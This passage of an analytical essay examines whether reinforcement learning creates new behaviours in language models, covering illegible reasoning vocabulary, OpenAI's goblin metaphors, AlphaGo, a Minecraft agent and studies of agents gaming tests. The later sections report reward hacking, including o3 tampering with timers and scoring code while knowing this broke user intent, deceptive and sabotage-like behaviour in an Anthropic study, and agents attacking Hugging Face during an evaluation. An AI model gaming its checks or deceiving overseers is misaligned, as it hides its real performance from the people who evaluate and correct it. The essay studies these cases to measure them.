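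Sullivan and Koller give a mathematical version of the argument. They define language drift as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $P_{\text{human}}$ is an idealised distribution of human reasoning and answers for prompt $x$. They prove that when the reward depends only on the final answer, this quantity can grow without limit while the average reward keeps rising. Supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit, because its training target is a fixed set of texts and a model that drifts too far from them does worse on that target.

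Sullivan and Koller also prove that capping the drift always lowers the highest achievable reward, and they conclude that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning to get better performance. But the theorem doesn't establish this, because the drift is a divergence averaged over human text, which becomes large whenever the model stops producing something that people produce, including mistakes. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90 per cent of the time. A model that gets it wrong once in a million tries has a drift of 1.1 nats by this definition, and one that gets it wrong once in a trillion has 2.4, even if both explain their answers exactly as people do. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that on problems people can't solve, correct answers would need different reasoning or words with different meanings.

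They trained three small base models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K. Each model had five runs of reinforcement learning and five of fine-tuning on worked solutions. To measure legibility, they showed increasingly long parts of each solution to three other models and asked them to guess the final answer. They left out the question so that the guess had to come from the reasoning.

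For Llama and Gemma, the readers found the reinforcement-trained models' reasoning harder to follow than the fine-tuned models', even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen's base model could already solve many of the problems, while Llama's and Gemma's could solve few, so Sullivan and Koller suggest that language drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour.

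The explanation is plausible, but three models and one dataset aren't enough to establish it. Llama's base model gave a correct answer in about 8 per cent of its attempts, so correct answers weren't especially rare. The comparison is also between two trained models, so fine-tuning on tidy worked solutions may have made reasoning easier to follow. That would produce the same gap even if reinforcement learning hadn't changed the base model's style.

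### A private shorthand

A second explanation is that the strange words help the model solve problems, perhaps because they carry more information than ordinary English. The best evidence for this is an experiment in which Jose cut off QwQ's reasoning at the first chunk with an illegibility score of 6 or more and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 53 per cent. Jose also describes this as 36 per cent more wrong answers. The two figures agree if the second is in percentage points and accuracy fell from about 68 to 32 per cent.

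The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the illegible text. Cutting the reasoning at that point also removes any clear reasoning that came later and stops the model from finishing its work. A control could cut fully legible reasoning at similar points and force an answer there too. If accuracy fell just as much, the drop would be due to the lost reasoning rather than its strange wording.

Jose also sampled 100 answers per question from QwQ and found almost no correlation (0.06) between how legible the reasoning was and whether the answer was correct. If illegible reasoning worked better, answers that used more of it should have been right more often, so Jose considers an efficient private code unlikely. The words might still help less directly, for example by prompting the model to begin the next useful step.

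Writing "disclaim" ten times in a row probably doesn't save space either. Even abbreviations don't always save space. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training penalised long reasoning, sometimes shortens animal names in logic puzzles, writing "Dg", which takes two tokens, for "Dog", which takes one. One passage in this shorthand used 92 tokens where full words would have used 89. The shorthand looks more like an imitation of hurried human notes, which the base model would have seen often, than a code that training had optimised.

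1a3orn proposes another way that meaningless words could be useful. A model stuck in a repetitive line of thought can fill its recent text with something else, much as a person might take a break. In one excerpt, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" many times, then writes "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and returns to the problem. If such interruptions sometimes lead to a correct answer, training will reinforce them.

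Removing the strange words and letting the model continue could help distinguish between these ideas. If the words are a real shorthand, they should be essential, so accuracy should fall sharply. It should fall less if they only break up repetition, and hardly at all if they are accidental. The test is imperfect because removing words can also lower accuracy simply by leaving the model with text it wouldn't have written.

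Sullivan and Koller's experiment with small models gives some evidence against a single best shorthand. With other runs of the same model as readers, the Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at interpreting each other's outputs than the fine-tuned ones were. If one code were much more efficient than the alternatives, we might expect separate runs to arrive at it. But different codes could work equally well, so random drift isn't the only possible explanation.

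### Later training on the reasoning text

Developers often train a model further after reinforcement learning, which can make its reasoning text better or worse. The long repetitions in o3's reasoning may have come mostly from safety training, which included fine-tuning on reasoning text. The excerpts that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published from before safety training fit that explanation. They contain odd grammar, such as "Myself want to pass", but no long runs of "disclaim" or "illusions".

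Those excerpts already contain "vantage" and "illusions" in places where neither makes much sense. Safety training may therefore have turned an existing quirk into endless repetition, but it probably didn't create the vocabulary. The evidence is thin because the excerpts are short and leave passages out. The researchers chart the use of "watchers" and similar terms during training but give no such counts for the repeated words. Counts from before and after safety training would settle much of the question.

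The Claude models show that a capable reasoning model can write readable chains of thought, which is evidence against the view that strong performance requires strange language. But they don't show that reinforcement learning keeps language readable by default, because Anthropic may have trained the reasoning text to be readable, either directly or by fine-tuning new models on older models' reasoning. Jose also suggests that the Claude models may have had less reinforcement learning for long reasoning, since they gained less from it than other models did.

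Claude models also have verbal habits, and users have made tools that translate "Claudish" into plain English. Sullivan and Koller reproduce an example in which one of these tools changes "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" to "Only owners can merge". The original is clumsy, but a programmer would understand it, and nothing suggests that a base model would assign it an especially low probability.

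### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the clearest account of how a reward changed a released model's wording, though the habit it describes is much milder. It explains why the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI started to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

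The numbers didn't seem alarming at the time, but the habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. This time, OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

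Some of that difference came from the instructions the model received with this personality, which asked it to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. To find out whether training had also contributed, researchers compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others written for the same task. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to give the creature outputs higher scores in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined. If mentioning the creatures had no effect on the score, the figure should have been about half. The percentage measures how consistent the preference was across datasets, but not how large the difference in scores was.

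The developers applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. One would expect this if training raised the words' logits with or without those instructions. Adding the same amount to a rare word's logit multiplies its probability by almost the same factor whether the word starts at one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

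The company then reused some of the models' outputs for supervised fine-tuning. The reward had made goblins more common in those outputs, so fine-tuning on the outputs made the next model more likely to write about goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

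OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. Mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions.

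This is convincing evidence that a reward shaped the models' language, even though the company doesn't report training the same model with and without the reward. The habit was strongest where the reward applied and grew during training, and the reward directly favoured it. But a 175 per cent rise is only a factor of 2.75, or about one nat. Best-of-3 sampling with a scorer that always preferred goblins could produce a rise of almost that size. The figure also compares ChatGPT before and after a release, and both versions had already been through reinforcement learning. The base model must have written "goblin" often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

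The fine-tuning loop could matter more than the size of any one increase. If a model's outputs become training data for its successor, the successor starts its own reinforcement learning with the habit already in place. Fourteen successive increases of 175 per cent would turn a one-in-a-million habit into a routine one, though each stage would add only a small part of the total change. The goblin habit went through far fewer stages. But a similar loop might explain why some of o3's vocabulary appears in GPT-5, if OpenAI trained GPT-5 on reasoning from earlier models. Comparing GPT-5 with the model at the start of its own reinforcement learning could then show little change in those words, because the large change would have happened in an earlier model.

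## Unexpected strategies in games and agentic tasks

Word counts can show that a model writes "goblin" more often than it used to, but they can miss a new strategy, because it may consist entirely of ordinary words or actions. People usually call a strategy unexpected because they hadn't seen it before, which is weak evidence of how often the model would have used it before reinforcement learning. This section starts with two game-playing systems because their developers had an estimate of that earlier rate or could watch the starting model play.

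### AlphaGo's move 37

Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished professional players. Fan Hui, a Go professional, says in a comment reproduced by Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human would have played it, and that AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a person would choose it.

AlphaGo began by learning to predict human moves, so its estimate of one in 10,000 is roughly how often a model that only imitated human play would choose move 37. Ten thousand samples from such a model would have about a 63 per cent chance of including the move at least once. A Go board has 361 points, and about 325 of them are empty after 36 moves. Picking an empty point at random would therefore produce move 37 about 30 times as often as imitating people would, so the difficulty lay in recognising that the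 move was good.

Tree search helped AlphaGo find Move 37. The program explored many possible continuations, at first favouring moves that people would probably play and then shifting towards moves that led to good positions. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, explains that the move must have had a very high action value to overcome its low probability of human play. The action value combined a value network's evaluation with the results of quick simulated games. Reinforcement learning contributed through the value network, which was trained on games that AlphaGo played against itself. AlphaGo's choice of Move 37 therefore resembles best-of-n sampling with an excellent scorer at least as much as it resembles a policy that has learned to play the move by default.

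In a conference talk, Yue and colleagues use move 37 as the standard for a real discovery and conclude that openly published reinforcement learning on language models may not have produced anything like it yet. They report that a preliminary test of Magistral-Medium, a near-frontier reasoning model, fits the pattern they found in smaller models. One reason they give is that text has far more possible outputs than Go, about $10^{10{,}000}$ compared with $10^{768}$. Another is that reinforcement learning in Go starts from scratch, while language models start from pretraining. Starting from scratch describes later Go programs better than the 2016 AlphaGo, which first learned from human games.

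### From crafting tables to diamonds

OpenAI's Minecraft agent is a stronger case, because the trained policy carried out the rare behaviour itself, without search. In Minecraft, players gather materials to make tools, and each tool gives access to further materials. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) first trained a model on about 70,000 hours of online videos to imitate human players, with the same mouse and keyboard controls. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes. A proficient player usually needs more than 20.

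| Starting model | Furthest tool-making step before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | none | occasional sticks, no reliable wood gathering |
| Imitation of all the videos | crafting tables | iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| The same, then videos of early play | crafting tables, 2.5 times as often | iron pickaxes in over 80% of games, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxes in 2.5% |

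People who had the same goal made iron pickaxes in 57 per cent of games, found diamonds in 15 per cent and made diamond pickaxes in 12 per cent. Their games lasted 20 minutes, twice as long as the agent's.

The imitation model made a crafting table about once every five hours of play, and Baker and colleagues did not see it get any further towards the pickaxe. They averaged over 2,500 hour-long games. If none of those games included even a wooden pickaxe, the true rate was probably below one game in 830. A diamond pickaxe requires nine more items after the crafting table. If the model had a one in 10 chance of getting each item once it had the previous one, it would succeed in one game in a billion. At 10 minutes per game, that is about 19,000 years of play per success, whereas the whole reinforcement learning run took about 25 years of simulated play. The one in 10 figure is only an illustration,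 but this is still good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a behaviour fairly common when the starting model would almost never have shown it.

Graded rewards made this possible. The agent earned 1 point for a wooden pickaxe, 4 for an iron one and 8 for a diamond one, with smaller rewards for materials along the way. But training from the first imitation model stalled at smelting iron. The researchers think this model was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had everything it needed. Fine-tuning it on videos of early play produced no new behaviours that they could see, yet the agent trained from the fine-tuned version learned to smelt iron. Neither starting model visibly smelted iron, but the fine-tuned one probably had a somewhat higher chance of doing so. The paper reports only one training run for each, so luck may also have played a part.

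A penalty for moving away from the pretrained model helped the agent get further. Without it, the agent learned to make only the early items, up to crafting tables. Baker and colleagues explain that learning to gather wood can erase skills needed later, before the agent can use them. Their penalty averages over the pretrained model's actions rather than the agent's, which is the usual choice, so it mainly discourages the agent from dropping actions the pretrained model would take. They gradually weakened the penalty, which let the agent move away once the later skills had begun to earn rewards.

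People already knew how to do all of this, and the pretrained model had learned from videos that included players smelting iron. The result concerns what the model did by itself. It doesn't show whether reinforcement learning can find a strategy that is missing from the training data.

### Agents that game their tests

Language-model agents can run programs and edit files, so they can sometimes get a high score on a programming task by interfering with the scoring. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3 gaming the timer, the comparison with the correct answer, or the scoring program. An early version of o3 did this in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30 per cent. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually gamed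 the scoring in every run.

The same model can therefore appear to cheat rarely or routinely, depending on the task. METR suggests that the model gamed RE-Bench more often because it could read the whole scoring function, though the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and different software connected the model to its tools. These rates may be too low, since the methods for finding suspicious runs missed some cases.

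Misunderstanding what users wanted doesn't explain o3's cheating. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat during training, because the tests probably resemble the environments where developers reward high scores. This is plausible, and METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more than earlier models. But METR reports no runs of o3 from before its reinforcement learning for comparison.

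By June 2026, models were gaming tasks often enough to make a measurement of ability unreliable. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted gamed runs as failures, 71 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but it warns that prompts and the wording of tasks can also affect the rate.

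In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes the incident as a reminder that developers can't count on closing every loophole in advance. But the incident alone doesn't show how often the agents' base models would do the same thing.

### Comparing models before and after

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning. It tested them in eight settings, including invented jobs in sales and customer service. The later model in each pair gamed its instructions between 32 and 170 per cent more often than the earlier one. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others.

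A rise of 170 per cent is about the same as the rise in ChatGPT's use of "goblin", which best-of-3 sampling could nearly match. The earlier models could therefore readily produce most of the behaviour in these tests. Some of the rise may also come from greater competence, since Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues observed that the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to have a chance to game it.

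*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a larger gap. It gave agents long tasks that had both honest solutions and shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. These percentages fit 1 and 25 cases out of 180, which is the number of tasks if each step in a chain counts separately. If Thaman counted this way, DeepSeek-V3's true rate could be as high as 3 per cent, and the increase could be much smaller than reported.

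Thaman calls this comparison observational because the two models differ in all of their training after the base model. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, not the finished DeepSeek-V3. Chat training could have made V3 less likely to take shortcuts than the base model, or better at completing tasks without them. Either change would make the effect of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning look larger than it was.

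*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it tests the same models before and after training. The researchers had trained two models to follow a written character, one through assigned rules and the other through rules grounded in values. Both were then given programming problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so they could pass only by gaming the tests. They rarely gamed them before reinforcement learning. After training that rewarded gaming, the gaming rate was 52 per cent for the model with assigned rules and 13 per cent for the other. After ordinary training on coding tasks, the rates were 0.5 and 6.4 per cent, respectively.

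The ordinary training serves as a control. For the model with assigned rules, it left the rate at 0.5 per cent, so more practice at coding doesn't explain the rise to 52 per cent. Rewarding the behaviour made it about 100 times as common, but a few hundred samples would probably reveal behaviour that occurs in one answer in 200. For the other model, ordinary training accounts for a good part of the increase. The models had tools during the training that rewarded gaming but not in this test, so the behaviour carried over to a different setting.

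### What the model knew beforehand

In November 2025, Anthropic studied reward hacking in real coding environments from its production training that could be gamed. Its researchers first taught a pretrained model about the exploits, through either synthetic documents or the prompt, and then applied reinforcement learning. The model learned to use the exploits and did so more often as training went on. In some tests it also behaved deceptively and attempted something like sabotage, as Thaman recounts. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model use known exploits more often, but it can't show that training discovered them, because the researchers had supplied them.

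Models can also acquire prior knowledge by accident. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turned the Countdown arithmetic puzzle into a programming task in which a model could either solve the puzzle or pass the check without solving it. Of eight instruction-tuned models, only two learned to cheat in this way through reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at solving the puzzle.

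The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the check, including fewer than 200 (about 1.2 per cent) that passed by gaming it. All the fine-tuned models still almost never gamed the check when reinforcement learning began. Several then quickly learned to do so, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up gaming it in 96 per cent of its answers. Someone who saw only the reinforcement learning run would probably conclude that the model had discovered the exploit during that run. In a later experiment that held the amount of fine-tuning data fixed, models trained on data with 10 or 20 per cent gaming examples started gaming the check earlier than those trained on data with 5 per cent.

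The examples may also have affected which part of the task a model gamed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen them, gamed the tests, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned from reinforcement learning alone, gamed the problem statement. The models differ, so the examples may not be the only reason, but Khalifa and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches a particular exploit as well as a general tendency to cheat. The smaller model evidently learned to cheat without demonstrations from the researchers, though its pretraining data may have described similar tricks.

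### How rare is too rare?

The most careful measurement of starting rates comes from a simpler setting. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept answers with no mathematical content, and the researchers sorted these non-answers into 14 families. For each family they calculated its exposure:

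$$\text{exposure}=N\,p\,a$$

$N$ is the number of answers per training step, $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that belong to the family, and $a$ is the chance that the judge accepts an answer from the family. The result is the expected number of rewarded non-answers in the first step.

The original model wrote a non-answer from any of the families only 19 times in 174,760 responses, or about once in 9,200. With 256 answers per step, it would average only 0.028 rewarded non-answers per step, even if the judge accepted every one. In the runs where an exploit took hold, the model had first collected between 234 and 804 rewarded examples of it. Collecting 234 at that rate would take about 8,400 steps, and the runs lasted 300. No exploit took hold in any run that started from a model without added examples.

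Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on data in which each family made up between 0.3 and 4 per cent of the examples. An exploit now took hold in 12 of 33 runs. The first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure in all 12, but the one the judge accepted most readily in only 6. This supports the theory that both the starting rate and the reward matter. It also shows that a behaviour with a rate of one in 9,200 can be too rare to turn up in a short run, even though it is easy to find by sampling.

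Exposure is less useful for predicting what happens later. In three runs with only two seeded families, the second family eventually replaced the first, although its starting exposure was below the level at which any exploit took hold first in the main runs. The judge accepted the later exploit more often, which fits Yao and colleagues' account of a rare but better-rewarded output overtaking a common one.

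The starting rate of gaming also doesn't determine how soon it becomes dominant. Deng and colleagues examined 325 training runs on programming problems, with two small Qwen3 models and two different loopholes. They recorded the first step at which at least half of the answers gamed the check. Some models with a higher starting rate took longer to reach that point. For the same starting model, the timing changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem. Deng and colleagues compared different training recipes, so their results are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who compared exploits within a run.

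Sampling more answers per problem could make the takeover happen earlier, presumably because it makes a rare exploit easier to find. If one answer in 1,000 games the check, a group of 16 answers contains an example 1.6 per cent of the time and a group of 64 contains one 6.2 per cent of the time. Gaming also tended to come earlier when training started with easy problems. Deng and colleagues suggest that when the hard problems are grouped together later in training, correct answers are too scarce to compete with gamed ones.

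### The missing control

When a trained agent surprises its developers, the model it started from may already have behaved that way fairly often, as seems to be the case in the open model pairs, where the increases were modest. The starting model may also have done it rarely, perhaps once in several hundred runs, before training made it common. Or the behaviour may have been practically out of reach until training taught the agent something else, as the Minecraft agent had to learn to make a furnace before it could smelt iron. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing the starting rate and how the behaviour developed during training, neither of which can be learned by watching the finished agent.

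The missing control is to run the starting checkpoint, the model saved just before reinforcement learning, many times in the same environment with the same tools. Developers could do this for released models because they have both the checkpoint and the environment, but it would take a lot of computing. By the bound given earlier for zero successes, 300 runs without the exploit would show only that its rate is below about 1 per cent, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 such runs. Agents' runs can last hours, so developers may have to choose a few short tasks.

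The starting checkpoint and the trained agent should also have the same instructions, time limit and memory. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested agents that remembered their earlier games. They often needed several games, including wins and losses, to find a loophole, and after using it once they almost always used it again. Two of the five models didn't exploit any loopholes in this setting. If the starting checkpoint plays single games without memory and the trained agent remembers earlier games, the effects of experience within a session could be mistaken for the effects of reinforcement learning.

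A starting checkpoint might also fail to use an exploit because it can't handle the tools. Researchers could test this by letting the trained agent work until just before the exploit and then handing over to the starting checkpoint, much as Zhou and Li supplied the openings of puzzle solutions. If the checkpoint usually used the exploit, training had mainly taught the agent to reach that point, but if it almost never did, training had changed what the agent does once it gets there. Repeating the test with checkpoints saved during training would show when the agent's behavior at that point began to change, and what it had learned by then.
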